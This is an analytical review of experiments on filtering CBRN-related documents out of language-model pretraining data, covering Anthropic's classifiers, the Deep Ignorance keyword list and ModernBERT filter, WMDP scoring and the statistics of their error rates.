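Chen and colleagues got harmless documents by having Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer the chemistry and biology questions in MMLU, and harmful ones by having a helpful-only version of the same model answer CBRN questions from WMDP. On this set the judge reached an F1 of 0.96 and the fine-tuned classifier 0.94, and the other methods they scored did worse. The judge's advantage was small for a model that costs far more to run. If each classifier's precision and recall were equal, the judge missed 4 harmful documents in 100 and the fine-tuned classifier missed 6.

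The researchers did not score the name list because F1 would have understated how well it did its narrow job. A list that flagged 30% of the harmful documents and no harmless ones would be working as intended, but its precision of 1 and recall of 0.3 would give it an F1 of only 0.46.

These documents are much easier to classify than a web crawl. Each one is a language model's cleanly written answer to a single question, so the set has no long reports with one hazardous page and no half-broken forum threads. The harmless half covers school and college science, while WMDP questions are mostly at expert level. A classifier could therefore separate many of the documents by how specialised they are, without detecting harm. A filter is most likely to misclassify expert-level text on a harmless subject, such as the virology review in the last section, and the harmless half contains little such text.

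Some of the labels are doubtful too. *Token Buncher* (2025), a paper on protecting models against harmful further training, describes a significant portion of WMDP as benign specialised knowledge. One of its examples is a question about the advantages of a computational method for screening DNA orders, which is a safety measure. If Chen and colleagues used that question, a judge that correctly called the answer harmless would have been marked wrong.

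The test set may also have favoured the methods that run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since versions of that model wrote all the documents. Holdout loss should have benefited most. A helpful-only model wrote the harmful half of the test set, and the prompted canary was also a helpful-only model, so it should have predicted that text unusually well. Holdout loss still did worse than a small fine-tuned classifier, which counts against the method.

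Chen and colleagues also read samples of the pretraining documents flagged as harmful and found that the samples matched the information they wanted to remove. This check is useful because it used real text, but it tests precision, not recall.

### How the training test worked

For the second test, they trained models from scratch in pairs, one on an unfiltered corpus and one on a filtered corpus with the same number of examples. They built the filtered corpus from a larger initial pool, because a model trained on less text might have done worse on every subject, hazardous or not. However, the filtered model also learns from the replacement text, so it can score slightly higher on some tests.

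WMDP questions measured the knowledge they wanted to remove. The chemistry and biology questions in MMLU measured the harmless knowledge most at risk, and they added tests of prose, code, mathematics and MMLU as a whole. They report every result relative to the unfiltered model. For multiple-choice questions the formula is

score = (accuracy with filtering − chance) / (accuracy without filtering − chance),

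and for prose and code, where they measured perplexity, it is

score = 2 − (perplexity with filtering / perplexity without filtering).

In both cases a score of 1 means that filtering changed nothing. A score of 0 means that the filtered model does no better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, or that its perplexity on prose has doubled. Doubled perplexity is an increase of one bit per token in the model's loss, which would be a severe decline for a language model. A score of 0.97 therefore represents a different decline in performance on prose than on MMLU.

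A filter gives different results at different thresholds, so Chen and colleagues plotted each filter as a curve of WMDP score against science score. The better filter has the lower WMDP score at the same science score, whatever its threshold. They used science scores for the comparison because overly aggressive filters did the most damage there.

Anthropic tested only three filters by training models on the filtered data: the fine-tuned classifier alone, that classifier with the name list added, and that classifier with the judge as a second step. It did not test fastText or holdout loss this way. Their lower F1 scores are weak grounds for ruling them out, because F1 predicted the judge's performance so badly.

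### What the 33% reduction means

Anthropic chose to use the fine-tuned classifier by itself. At a threshold of 0.939 and what Chen and colleagues call a medium model size, filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chance is 25%, so the margin above chance fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction given in their summary. As a share of the raw accuracy, the fall is only 9%.

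The calculation is fair, but it starts from a low baseline of knowledge. If a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4, where k is the share of answers it knows, so we can calculate k from its score. For comparison, a recent model built for programming had the lowest WMDP scores of the four models tested in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

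| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model | Code World Model (biology only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on WMDP | 33.7% | 30.8% | 78.1% |
| Points above chance | 8.7 | 5.8 | 53.1 |
| Share of answers known, if the rest are guesses | 11.6% | 7.7% | 70.8% |

Under this simple model of guessing, filtering reduced the number of answers learned by about four per hundred questions. Llama 4 Maverick, another model in the same report, scored 86.4% on biology. An experiment with a model that had learned 12% of the answers can show that a filter changes what the model learns, but not whether the filter would keep a much stronger model from learning the other answers, many of which the medium model never learned even from unfiltered text.

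The 25% baseline is also questionable, because always choosing the longest answer scores much higher than that on the biology questions. If the unfiltered model learned even a little of this pattern, some of its 8.7 points above the baseline come from test-taking cues rather than knowledge of chemistry or biology, and filtering would not remove those points. If cues accounted for 3 points, for example, the filter would have removed 2.9 of the remaining 5.7, or about half of the real knowledge. The 33% figure could therefore understate the filter's effect as well as overstate it.

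Chen and colleagues report both accuracies with a margin of ±0.4 points but don't explain what it covers. If the two errors are independent, the error on the difference between the accuracies is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.6 points. The fall of 2.9 points is about five times that, which is a clear result if the margins are taken at face value. The same errors put the relative reduction between roughly 28% and 39%.

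However, a margin of 0.4 points is too small to include the variation due to which questions were chosen for the test. The standard error from that variation is √(p(1 − p)/n), for accuracy p on n questions. WMDP has 1,273 biology questions and 408 chemistry questions, according to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*. At 33.7% accuracy on these 1,681 questions, the standard error is about 1.2 points. Reducing it to 0.4 would take about 14,000 questions, nearly four times as many as WMDP contains. The ±0.4 is probably how much the score varies when the same questions are used again, perhaps with different worked examples in the prompt.

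The filtered model almost certainly does worse on these particular questions, but the claim that it has a third less knowledge of the subject in general has to be judged against the larger error. For the difference between two models, that error is about 1.6 points, so the fall is a bit less than twice the error. The 1.6-point figure is somewhat too high, because both models were tested on the same questions, and the more often their answers agree, the more of the chance variation cancels out.

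A repeat of the experiment should also be expected to show a slightly smaller effect because Chen and colleagues picked 0.939 from a range of thresholds, apparently after seeing the results, and the best of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one. If five thresholds were equally good and each accuracy had an independent error of 0.4 points, the best would look about half a point better than it really was. That would account for a noticeable part of the 2.9-point fall, but not all of it.

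The effect of filtering in larger models is harder to predict. It might weaken, because a stronger model could need fewer copies of a fact to learn it, or could work it out from related science. Some later evidence suggests that the effect grows instead. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that confines each dual-use subject to a removable part of the model. At seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, removing the part worked about as well as filtering the data, and the gap between models with and without the part widened as the models grew. This implies that the effect of filtering grew too, at least on how well the models predicted text, which was the only thing measured. The post also leaves open whether some dual-use capabilities are too entangled with general knowledge for any method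 to separate.

### Science, mathematics, code and prose

At the chosen threshold, Chen and colleagues found no significant drop on any of the tests of harmless capabilities. Across thresholds, filtering did not seem to hurt prose, code, MMLU as a whole, or chemistry and biology. Mathematics scores fell at some thresholds and rose at others. Hardly any text about weapons teaches mathematics, so these changes are probably chance. They give a rough indication of how much a score can vary without any effect from the filter.

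The prose and code results suggest that filtering did little general damage, but they are a poor measure of its effect on chemistry. Suppose that 1% of the tokens in the prose test concern chemistry, and that filtering raises the model's perplexity on those tokens by 50%, which would be a severe loss. The perplexity of the whole test would then rise by only 0.4%, giving a score of 0.996.

Only the science questions are left to show whether filtering also removed harmless knowledge. If their margins of error were similar to those on WMDP, a drop of about one point could be statistically insignificant. Such a drop could still matter, because a model that scores 33.7% on WMDP is unlikely to be far above chance on college chemistry either, and one point might be a tenth of what it knows. The questions are also easier than the material a CBRN filter is likely to remove by mistake, so a model could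 lose most of its knowledge of harmless postgraduate virology and still do just as well on a college biology exam.

Another team found a similar selective effect, so the evidence for one is stronger than this experiment alone would suggest. O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, wrote in a forum post that the two projects had reached the same broad conclusion with different methods, though he found both hard to reconcile with negative results from OpenAI. The UK's AI Security Institute cites both projects in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) as evidence that filtering can weaken one domain and leave others largely intact. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) makes a stronger claim, citing both for the promise of reducing dangerous capabilities "robustly". Only the work of O'Brien and colleagues is direct evidence for that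 claim, because Chen and colleagues did not train their filtered models further on harmful text and leave to future work how much of the reduction an attacker could reverse.

### Why the judge made the filter worse

Adding the name list to the fine-tuned classifier makes the filter remove more documents, while adding the judge makes it remove fewer. Chen and colleagues used the name list for what they call parallel flagging, in which the filter removes a document if either classifier flags it. They call the combination with the judge a "2-step classifier". The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they presumably ran it only on the documents that the fine-tuned classifier had flagged and removed those that both had flagged.

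| Filter | Removes a document if | Recall at the same threshold | WMDP performance of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier alone | the classifier flags it | baseline | lower than without filtering |
| With the name list | either one flags it | equal or higher | about the same as with the classifier alone |
| With the judge | both flag it | equal or lower | slightly higher than without filtering |

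The name list did not consistently improve results. Chen and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned classifier already caught much of the harmful text containing the listed names. This is plausible because technical documents full of such names are among the easiest to recognise. Many of the documents that only the list flagged may have been news reports and histories, which would have helped the model little on WMDP questions.

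The judge's failure is more surprising, especially because the labelled documents and the test of the trained model both drew on WMDP. The judge could recognise text that answers WMDP questions, yet filtering with it did not stop a model from learning to answer those questions.

Chen and colleagues offer two possible explanations, one of which is that real pretraining documents differ from the synthetic ones. This is surely part of the answer, but it should apply to the fine-tuned classifier too, because the method they cite for training it also uses examples generated by language models. Something else must have made the judge more sensitive to the change, possibly the length of the documents. A synthetic answer states the hazardous information within a few sentences, while a journal article may spread it over twenty pages of routine methods, none of which obviously breaks a rule.

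Their other explanation is that a model learns the nuances of harm better from labelled examples than from a simple prompt, which fits the chatbot results of Sharma and colleagues. But with that prompt, the classifier reached an F1 of 0.96 on the synthetic documents. The prompt's wording can explain the failure only if it mattered much more on real text than on synthetic text, so this explanation depends on the first one.

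The two-step design could also have eliminated the filter's effect, since escalation lowers recall. The recall of the whole filter is the first step's recall multiplied by the share of those catches that the second step confirms. If both classifiers performed on the corpus roughly as they did on the labelled documents, this would be about 0.94 × 0.96, or 90%. That is only slightly worse than the fine-tuned classifier alone, and too small a loss to eliminate the whole effect. But if the judge confirmed only one in five of the harmful documents it saw, recall would fall to 19%, and the filtered corpus would still contain most of the hazardous text.

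Missed documents do weaken filtering in other experiments. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tested ways to keep models from learning a chosen subject, such as the biology in Wikipedia. When some labels were wrong, filtering removed less of the knowledge than two methods that assign the subject to its own set of parameters. With the better of those methods, unlabelled text on the subject still changed mostly those parameters, which the developer can then remove. Filtering provides no similar way to remove what the model learns from documents the filter missed.

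A developer can normally make up for a strict second step by loosening the first, as Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes for chatbots. If the judge had cleared mostly harmless documents, the two-step filter should have given a better curve with a looser first step, but it gave a worse one. The judge was therefore probably clearing the documents from which the model learned its WMDP answers.

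The judge may have been right to clear these papers. WMDP questions deliberately cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge or leads up to it, and a constitution that targets practical help with weapons would permit much of it. If the fine-tuned classifier was as prone to flagging harmless graduate-level chemistry as the related chatbot classifiers, it would have removed such papers by mistake and achieved a better WMDP result by doing so. The judge's high F1 counts against this explanation, because it means the judge flagged nearly all the synthetic WMDP answers, including any benign ones. The explanation holds only if the judge was less likely to flag material in a paper than in a direct answer to a question.

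Near a score of 1, errors of ±0.4 points in two accuracies amount to about 0.07 on the relative scale, so the slight increase in WMDP performance with the two-step filter may well be noise. The simpler filter, the fine-tuned classifier, scored 0.67 at its chosen threshold. That is below 1 by about five times the error, so noise probably does not explain why the two-step filter failed to match it.

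O'Brien and colleagues also filtered in two stages, with a keyword list followed by a small fine-tuned classifier, and their models scored close to chance on tests of hazardous biology. A second stage therefore doesn't necessarily ruin a filter, and the problem at Anthropic was more likely specific to this judge and its rules. Reading a few hundred of the documents that the judge cleared would do a lot to separate the explanations, and would cost far less than training another pair of models.

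## The keyword list and small classifier of the Deep Ignorance project

O'Brien and colleagues built a two-stage filter that combines a keyword list with ModernBERT, a small language model they fine-tuned to recognise hazardous biology. The project was a collaboration between the UK's AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that trains open models. They published their code and described their filter in far more detail than Anthropic described its own, so readers can calculate some error rates that they don't state. As a precaution, they did not release the documents the filter removed.

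The filter covers only the biological part of CBRN. It targets the proxy knowledge that WMDP's biology questions test, and the harmless examples in the classifier's training data include papers on chemistry and physics. Applying the same design to chemical or nuclear weapons would require a new keyword list, new labelled examples and a newly trained classifier.

### One document's path through the filter

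One of the removed documents that O'Brien and colleagues reprint is a short news story about oil prices, which reports fears that a new coronavirus variant would reduce demand. Removing it was plainly a mistake, but its path through the filter shows how each stage works.

A program first searches each document for 6,178 listed terms. Documents with fewer than two of them stay in the pretraining corpus without further checks, and 91.58% of the 410 million documents pass this way. The oil story went on to the second stage, so it must have contained at least two listed terms, probably in its sentences about the virus.

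ModernBERT then scores the documents the list flagged. It accepts at most 8,192 tokens at a time, roughly 6,000 English words, so the filter splits longer documents into chunks. Each chunk gets a score between 0 and 1, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above 0.0105. The oil story fits into one chunk, which scored above the threshold.

Going by the highest chunk score avoids the dilution that affects name density and fastText, since one hazardous chapter is enough to remove a long report. But it also gives long harmless documents more chances to fail. If each harmless chunk has a probability q of scoring above the threshold, independently of the others, a document of n chunks fails with probability

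1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each chunk has a 5% chance of failing (q), a ten-chunk document fails about 40% of the time. The rule of two listed terms is also biased against long documents, because they have more room for a second term. Both stages are therefore more likely to flag a biology textbook than a shorter text on the same subject.

O'Brien and colleagues tested different combinations of the two filtering stages, the keyword list and the ModernBERT classifier. They trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of annealing, a shorter final stage of pretraining on better and more specialised text. Their Strong Filter uses the list alone in both phases and removes every document with at least two listed terms. Their Weak Filter uses the list alone on the web text and adds ModernBERT for the annealing data. They also trained a model with both stages applied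 throughout.

| | Pretraining corpus | Annealing data |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 410 million | 89 million |
| Removed by the list alone | 8.42% | 9.36% |
| Removed by the list and ModernBERT, threshold 0.0105 | not reported | 4.96% |
| Removed by the list and ModernBERT, threshold 0.5 | 0.94% | 2.02% |

For its Weak Filter, Deep Ignorance replaced the documents removed from the annealing data with ones that the keyword list had flagged but ModernBERT had cleared. This kept the share of scientific text about the same, so that the model would not lose general scientific knowledge merely because it saw less scientific text.

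### How they built the list

WMDP comes with 24,453 biology papers on the target topics and 66,360 on general biology. Li and colleagues assembled both collections and used their own keyword search to keep the target topics out of the general one. O'Brien and colleagues split the papers into training, tuning and test sets, and drew their keywords from the 15,231 target papers in the training set.

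Deep Ignorance used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to extract specialised biological terms from each paper that would be rare or absent outside scientific writing. The prompt excluded everyday English, words common to many sciences, and terms that became widely known during the COVID-19 pandemic. In a second pass, Llama classified each term on its own as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. A term was kept if it met any one of a list of criteria.

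The last step removed terms that are common throughout biology. O'Brien and colleagues describe the formula ambiguously, but in their summary, at least 40% of a term's occurrences had to be in target papers. If nₜ target papers and nₒ other papers contain the term, the rule is

nₜ / (nₜ + nₒ) ≥ 0.4.

Deep Ignorance chose the value of 0.4 by trying several on the tuning set. A term can meet this threshold even if most of the papers that mention it are harmless. For example, a laboratory reagent that appears in 200 target papers and 300 others has a share of exactly 0.4, so it stays on the list. The training set has 15,231 target papers and 59,041 others, so a term spread evenly over all of them would have a share of 0.21. A term with a share of 0.4 is about 2.6 times as common in target papers as in the others.

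O'Brien and colleagues published a random sample of 100 terms from the keyword list. It includes the names of many viruses, but also of standard laboratory supplies, types of immune cell, routine methods and a whole branch of biology. A document that contains any two of these terms goes to the second stage or, in the Strong Filter, is removed.

Deep Ignorance states in its main text that the keywords came from all 24,453 target papers, but in its appendix that they came from only the 15,231 in the training set. If the main text were right, the list would include terms taken from the test papers, and the test would exaggerate the list's recall. The appendix is probably correct, because it is more specific and describes the usual practice.

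### What the list catches on test documents

O'Brien and colleagues tested the list on two sets of documents. The smaller set contains papers and rewritten versions of papers, and the larger one adds web documents that Llama had labelled. The paper does not report the false positives in the table below, which are calculated from its figures. The larger set has 10,809 target documents, and a recall of 98.21% means the list caught about 10,616 of them. At a precision of 44.02%, the list must have flagged about 24,100 documents in total, so about 13,500 of those were harmless, or 69% of the 19,521 harmless documents in the set.

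| | Papers and rewrites | With web documents added |
|---|---|---|
| Target documents | 9,782 | 10,809 |
| Harmless documents | 12,884 | 19,521 |
| Recall | 98.02% | 98.21% |
| Precision | 58.28% | 44.02% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| False positives | about 6,860 | about 13,500 |
| False positive rate | 53% | 69% |

The false positive rate is higher on the larger set because O'Brien and colleagues added only web documents that the list had already flagged, so the list was bound to flag them again. The 6,637 harmless web documents raised the number of false positives by about 6,640; the difference is due to rounding. Recall rose slightly for the same reason, since the list was also bound to flag the 1,027 web documents labelled as targets.

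The 98% recall therefore applies only to papers and rewrites of papers, and nobody has measured the list's recall on web text. Even for papers the figure is probably too high, because the test papers come from the same collection as the papers from which the keywords were taken. The rewrites, which make up three quarters of the target documents in the smaller set, are not a much harder test, because the prompts for two of the three kinds of rewrite included an instruction to keep all technical terminology, which is what the list matches.

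The 53% false positive rate on the smaller set is more informative and more worrying. The list flags more than half of a collection from which Li and colleagues had already tried to exclude the target topics. Most of the harmless documents in the set are general biology papers and rewrites of them. Papers on economics or law presumably contain few of the listed terms, so the rate for biology alone is probably higher still. A developer who used the list alone would remove a large part of ordinary biology along with the hazardous material.

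### Why the list flags only 8.42% of the corpus

The keyword list flags 69% of harmless test documents but a far smaller share of the corpus, because the test sets consist of scientific text and of web documents that the list had already flagged. Most web pages are not about biology, and a page about football or mortgages rarely contains two specialised biological terms.

Llama labelled about 75,000 web documents that the list had flagged, and classified 8,538 of them (11.4%) as targets. If these documents are a fair sample of what the list flags, its precision on web text is about 11%. The list flags 8.42% of the corpus, so the targets it catches make up about 1% of the corpus, and the harmless documents it flags make up about 7.5%. Its false positive rate is therefore about 7.5% on the web, compared with 69% on the larger test set.

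These estimates depend on Llama's labels, which tend to over-include. Llama was instructed to count borderline documents as targets and to favour the target label for technical text about COVID. A biologist with stricter criteria would probably find fewer targets among the same documents, which would put the list's precision below 11%.

About 34.5 million documents in the pretraining corpus contain two or more listed terms, and these figures imply that about 30 million of them are harmless. These false positives matter little when the list is only a first stage, but they matter a lot in the Strong Filter, which uses the list alone.

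### Training ModernBERT

ModernBERT is a 2024 redesign of BERT, the small language model from the fastText comparison, and accepts much longer texts. O'Brien and colleagues used the larger of its two sizes, with about 0.4 billion parameters. They added a final layer to output the probability that a text belongs to the target, then trained all the parameters in one pass over 198,184 labelled documents. Two older models, the original BERT and a version trained on scientific papers, did worse in early trials, probably because they can process only short passages.

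The papers from WMDP were reliably labeled but varied little. Hazardous knowledge can also appear in lecture transcripts, news articles and exam questions, and a classifier trained only on journal papers may misjudge it there. Jansen and colleagues had a severe form of this problem when their classifiers, trained on tweets, flagged most of the web. O'Brien and colleagues therefore added three other kinds of training example.

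Deep Ignorance used a Llama model to rewrite every target paper, and a sample of the general biology papers, as a lecture, an article and an exam. All versions of a paper went into the same set as the original, because testing the classifier on one version of a paper after training it on another would overstate its accuracy. Papers from other fields were added as harmless examples, including economics, physics, chemistry, law and offensive cybersecurity, which is hazardous but outside this filter's target. The web documents labelled by Llama were also added, so that the classifier would learn from the kind of text it was going to sort.

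| Training documents | Target | Harmless | Share that are targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Rewrites | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
| Web documents | 6,485 | 53,051 | 11% |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 | 34% |

Llama labelled a small sample of the web documents, and ModernBERT learned from those labels to classify millions of others. Llama has 70 billion parameters and needs nearly 180 times as much compute per token as ModernBERT, so running it on every document the keyword list flagged would have been very expensive. However, ModernBERT also learned Llama's mistakes, including its generous approach to COVID.

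The rewrites vary the form of a text more than its vocabulary, so they provide few examples of hazardous knowledge in plain words. Also, 71% of the rewrites are targets, compared with 21% of the papers, so a classifier could learn that a text in the style of an exam or a machine-written lecture is more likely to be hazardous, whatever its subject. If O'Brien and colleagues had rewritten equal shares of the harmless and target papers, 21% of the rewrites would have been targets too.

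The scientific texts in the annealing data are also much shorter than the training papers. The target papers average several thousand tokens. The scientific part of the annealing data comes mainly from the index Semantic Scholar, and its documents average fewer than 400 tokens, so most are probably only titles and abstracts. ModernBERT was trained largely on full papers and was then used to classify these shorter texts, which mention a subject without explaining much of it.

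O'Brien and colleagues built a test set of 30,330 documents but report only the list's scores on it. They give no precision, recall or F1 for ModernBERT in either the 2025 paper or the version published at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They also did not measure either stage on the real corpus, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They argue indirectly that recall must be high enough, because models trained on the filtered text scored close to chance on tests of the target knowledge. This is good evidence that the filter as a whole works, but the Weak Filter used ModernBERT only on the annealing data, so the list could account for most of the effect.

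### What the threshold changes

If the classifier's score is read as a probability, a threshold of 0.0105 removes a document unless the classifier is about 99% sure it is harmless. O'Brien and colleagues chose a value that removed about 5% of the annealing documents, and did little further tuning because they wanted to avoid fitting the filter too closely to their tests. They preferred to remove too much rather than too little.

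The Deep Ignorance project also trained a model on data filtered with a threshold of 0.5, which removes a document only if the classifier rates it as more likely than not to be a target. Comparing the two thresholds shows how ModernBERT's scores are distributed across the annealing documents that the keyword list flagged.

| Highest chunk score | Share of annealing documents | Share of flagged documents | Removed at 0.0105 | Removed at 0.5 |
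|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0105 | 4.40% | 47% | no | no |
| 0.0105 to 0.5 | 2.94% | 31% | yes | no |
| Above 0.5 | 2.02% | 22% | yes | yes |

The stricter filter removes about 2.6 million annealing documents that the classifier rates as probably harmless. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many of them are targets. If the scores were accurate probabilities, between 1% and 50% of these documents could be targets, depending on how their scores are distributed. O'Brien and colleagues released the model trained with the threshold at 0.5 but left it out of their main tests, so they offer no direct evidence of what the extra removals achieve.

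At a threshold of 0.5, ModernBERT removes 0.94% of documents from the pretraining corpus. Llama would have labelled an estimated 0.96% as targets, based on its sample. The match suggests that ModernBERT learned how often Llama flags web documents, but the two could still disagree about which documents to flag.

The low threshold may also explain why a second stage did less damage here than at Anthropic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether a document broke the rules, so a doubtful one, such as a paper that seemed merely technical, could pass. The Deep Ignorance filter removes doubtful documents, because it keeps a flagged document only if ModernBERT's score for harmful content is below 0.0105. The second stage still clears the safest-looking 47% of the documents that the list flags in the annealing data.

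Removing the second stage makes the filter stricter, while adding a third could improve precision. For example, a large judge model could review only the documents that score between 0.0105 and 0.5, which are difficult for ModernBERT to classify.

### Where the compute goes

O'Brien and colleagues estimate that preparing and running the full two-stage filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰ operations, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² used to train one model. The estimate leaves out the keyword search, which used negligible compute.

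| Step | Operations | Share of the filter's total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the rewrites | 1.33 × 10²⁰ | 51% |
| Labelling web documents with Llama | 4.45 × 10¹⁹ | 17% |
| Training ModernBERT | 6.08 × 10¹⁸ | 2% |
| Running ModernBERT on the pretraining corpus | 6.92 × 10¹⁹ | 26% |
| Running ModernBERT on the annealing data | 7.77 × 10¹⁸ | 3% |

About 70% of the compute went into preparing the classifier, mostly into generating synthetic documents with a large model. A developer has to do this only once, so filtering another corpus of the same size would take about 0.25% of the training compute. The Weak Filter, which doesn't run ModernBERT on the pretraining corpus, took 0.61%, so skipping ModernBERT saved little.

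The largest item in the compute estimate, the rewrites, may be too high. The estimate assumes that Llama 3.3 70B wrote them, as does the appendix that gives the prompts, but the description of the training data names Llama 3.1 8B. If the 8B model wrote them, the rewrites took about a ninth of the stated compute, and the total falls from 0.83% to about 0.46%.

Counting operations, however, understates how much hardware time the filter used. The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or 2,880 processor-hours, while training a model took about 15,600 hours on the same type of processor. Filtering therefore used about 18% as much processor time as training, even though it needed only 0.25% as many operations. The graphics processors must have been idle or poorly used for most of the run, perhaps while they waited for the keyword search or for data to load. A team that rents its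 hardware would pay for those hours, though better engineering could probably recover much of the time.

Without the keyword list, ModernBERT would have to process every document. Scaling up the table's two figures for running it gives about 2.9% of the training compute, which is more than ten times what it took with the list but still a small addition. At this scale the list is convenient but not necessary, and it makes errors that the second stage cannot correct.

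### The errors that remain

O'Brien and colleagues read random samples of the documents their filter removed from each source in the annealing data. Most removed documents came from Semantic Scholar and the web. The Semantic Scholar documents were typically papers on medicine, public health and virology. The web documents included scientific papers but also many non-technical pages about the effects of COVID. Most of the removed documents from StackExchange, a collection of question-and-answer sites, were probably harmless. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that their filters likely have high false positive rates.

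"Deep Ignorance" reprints two removed documents from each of six sources, all flagged by both stages of the filter. Besides the oil story, they include a record of a basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short, a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering, and a set of French translation exercises that mention drought monitoring. Most of the others cover ordinary medicine and biology, such as transplant rejection, prostate cancer and antibiotics. None of the twelve looks like help with a weapon, but twelve documents are too few to estimate the filter's precision, especially since small sources have as many examples as large ones.

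The basketball and oil stories were probably flagged because Llama was told to lean towards flagging COVID, and ModernBERT extended this from technical text to news. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the translation exercises confused a classifier trained only on English. The software question is harder to explain, though its question-and-answer format might have resembled the exam rewrites, most of which were targets. At a threshold of 0.0105, a small increase in a document's score is enough to remove it.

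Losing papers on antibiotics and transplants, unlike losing the basketball record, could harm a model's knowledge of science. Standard tests may miss the harm, as with Anthropic's filter. O'Brien and colleagues were surprised that removing nearly a tenth of the documents had so little effect on most general tests. They wrote on EleutherAI's blog that this result led them to see underfiltering as a more common concern than overfiltering.

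Underfiltering is also harder to detect in this design. A document with fewer than two listed terms never reaches ModernBERT, so it stays in the corpus even if the classifier would have flagged it. This could happen to a lecture explaining a technique in everyday language, a paper with unusual spellings or new names, or a forum answer too short to contain a second term.

The number of target documents that the list misses depends on its recall on web text, which has not been measured. If the list catches about 4 million target documents in the pretraining corpus, as Llama's labels imply, it would miss about 80,000 at 98% recall and about a million at 80%. Either number would be less than 0.3% of the 375 million documents that pass the list, so reading a few hundred of those would reveal little.

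O'Brien and colleagues could have used Llama, which they already had, to estimate the keyword list's recall. If Llama labelled 100,000 random documents that the list had passed, it should find about 20 targets if the list's recall were 98% and about 260 if it were 80%. Llama would also flag some harmless pages by mistake, so a biologist would have to check the documents it flagged. Labelling the 75,000 documents flagged by the list took 0.14% of the training compute, so labelling this larger sample would take only about 0.2%. The new labels could also help to train a classifier that works without the list.

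## What the Deep Ignorance models learned and did not learn

To measure what their filters kept out of a model, O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on the unfiltered data and one for each filter design. All the models have the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, and each trained on 550 billion tokens. Filtering left slightly less text than that, so the filtered models trained on a small part of it twice. Apart from this repetition and the replacement documents in the Weak Filter's annealing data, the models differ only in the filter, so a large gap in scores has few other explanations.

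O'Brien and colleagues deliberately kept the models weak, aiming for only 50% accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, and spent the rest of their compute budget on filtering experiments. A contract worth $476,000 covered all the pretraining runs. The unfiltered model scored 52.79%, compared with 72.43% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open-weight model of similar size. It still had much more knowledge for the filters to remove than the unfiltered model in Anthropic's experiment, which scored only 33.7% on WMDP.

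### Rebuilding the biology test

Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right, so an ordinary score mixes knowledge with skill at guessing. O'Brien and colleagues made two new versions of the test to separate knowledge from guessing.

To build the robust multiple-choice set, the researchers gave three large open-weight models the four answer choices for each of the 1,273 questions, without the question. The models still got between 50% and 55% right. The researchers then dropped the 405 questions that all three had answered correctly, which left 868. Three models guessing at random would all be right on one question in 64, or about 20 in total, so the answer choices for nearly all of the 405 must contain some clue.

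The "robust" set is slightly less robust than its name suggests. Subtracting the 405 shared successes from each model's total shows that, without seeing the question, the models still answered between 233 and 291 of the remaining 868 correctly, or 27% to 34%. A model that knows none of the relevant biology could therefore score above 25% on the robust set, and perhaps 34% if it used the clues as well as the best of the three large models did.

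The dropped questions also measured some knowledge of biology. The unfiltered model got 73% of them right and the Strong Filter model 49%, although both had the same clues. Spotting the one plausible statement among four evidently takes some knowledge of the field. Without these questions, the score is a cleaner measure of knowledge but no longer captures some of the knowledge that filtering removed.

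The second version, the cloze set, hides the alternatives. The model gets only the question, and a program calculates how probable each of the four answers is as a continuation. For an answer a of n tokens to a question q, the score is

s(a) = (1/n) Σ log p(aₜ | q, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁),

and the answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. The division by n is there because every extra token multiplies in another probability below 1, which would let short answers win almost regardless of their content. The model can't compare the answers with one another, so the most obvious clues disappear. O'Brien and colleagues left out 197 questions that don't work without the alternatives, such as those with "all of the above" among the answers, and kept 1,076. This format is much harder. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct drops from 72% on the full test to 46% on the cloze set.

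A filtered model might also do badly because the filter had removed practice questions along with the biology. To check this, the researchers trained the unfiltered and Weak Filter models further on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents that had been screened with the keyword list. Both models gained about two points on the robust set, and the gap between them stayed just under ten points, so lack of practice doesn't explain it.

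### The filters compared

In the table, "list" means the keyword list alone, and "both" means the list followed by ModernBERT. The last column averages scores on MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading comprehension (PIQA, HellaSwag and LAMBADA).

| Web text | Annealing data | Robust set | Cloze set | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| unfiltered | unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% | 56.05% |
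| list (Strong Filter) | list | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% | 55.53% |
| list (Weak Filter) | both | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% | 57.88% |
| both | both | 35.25% | 25.74% | 43.91% | 57.37% |
| both | list | 36.75% | 25.19% | 43.16% | 56.22% |

All four filters removed a lot of the target knowledge. On the cloze set, the filtered models score between 24% and 27%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. On the robust set they score between 34% and 37%, keeping between half and two thirds of the unfiltered model's margin above 25%. Clues that remain in the robust set could explain much of the gap between the two sets, since one of the large models reached 34% there without seeing the questions. In that case, the filtered models have almost none of the knowledge that the test covers. Alternatively, they may have a little knowledge that helps only when the answer choices are shown. The scores can't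 distinguish between these explanations.

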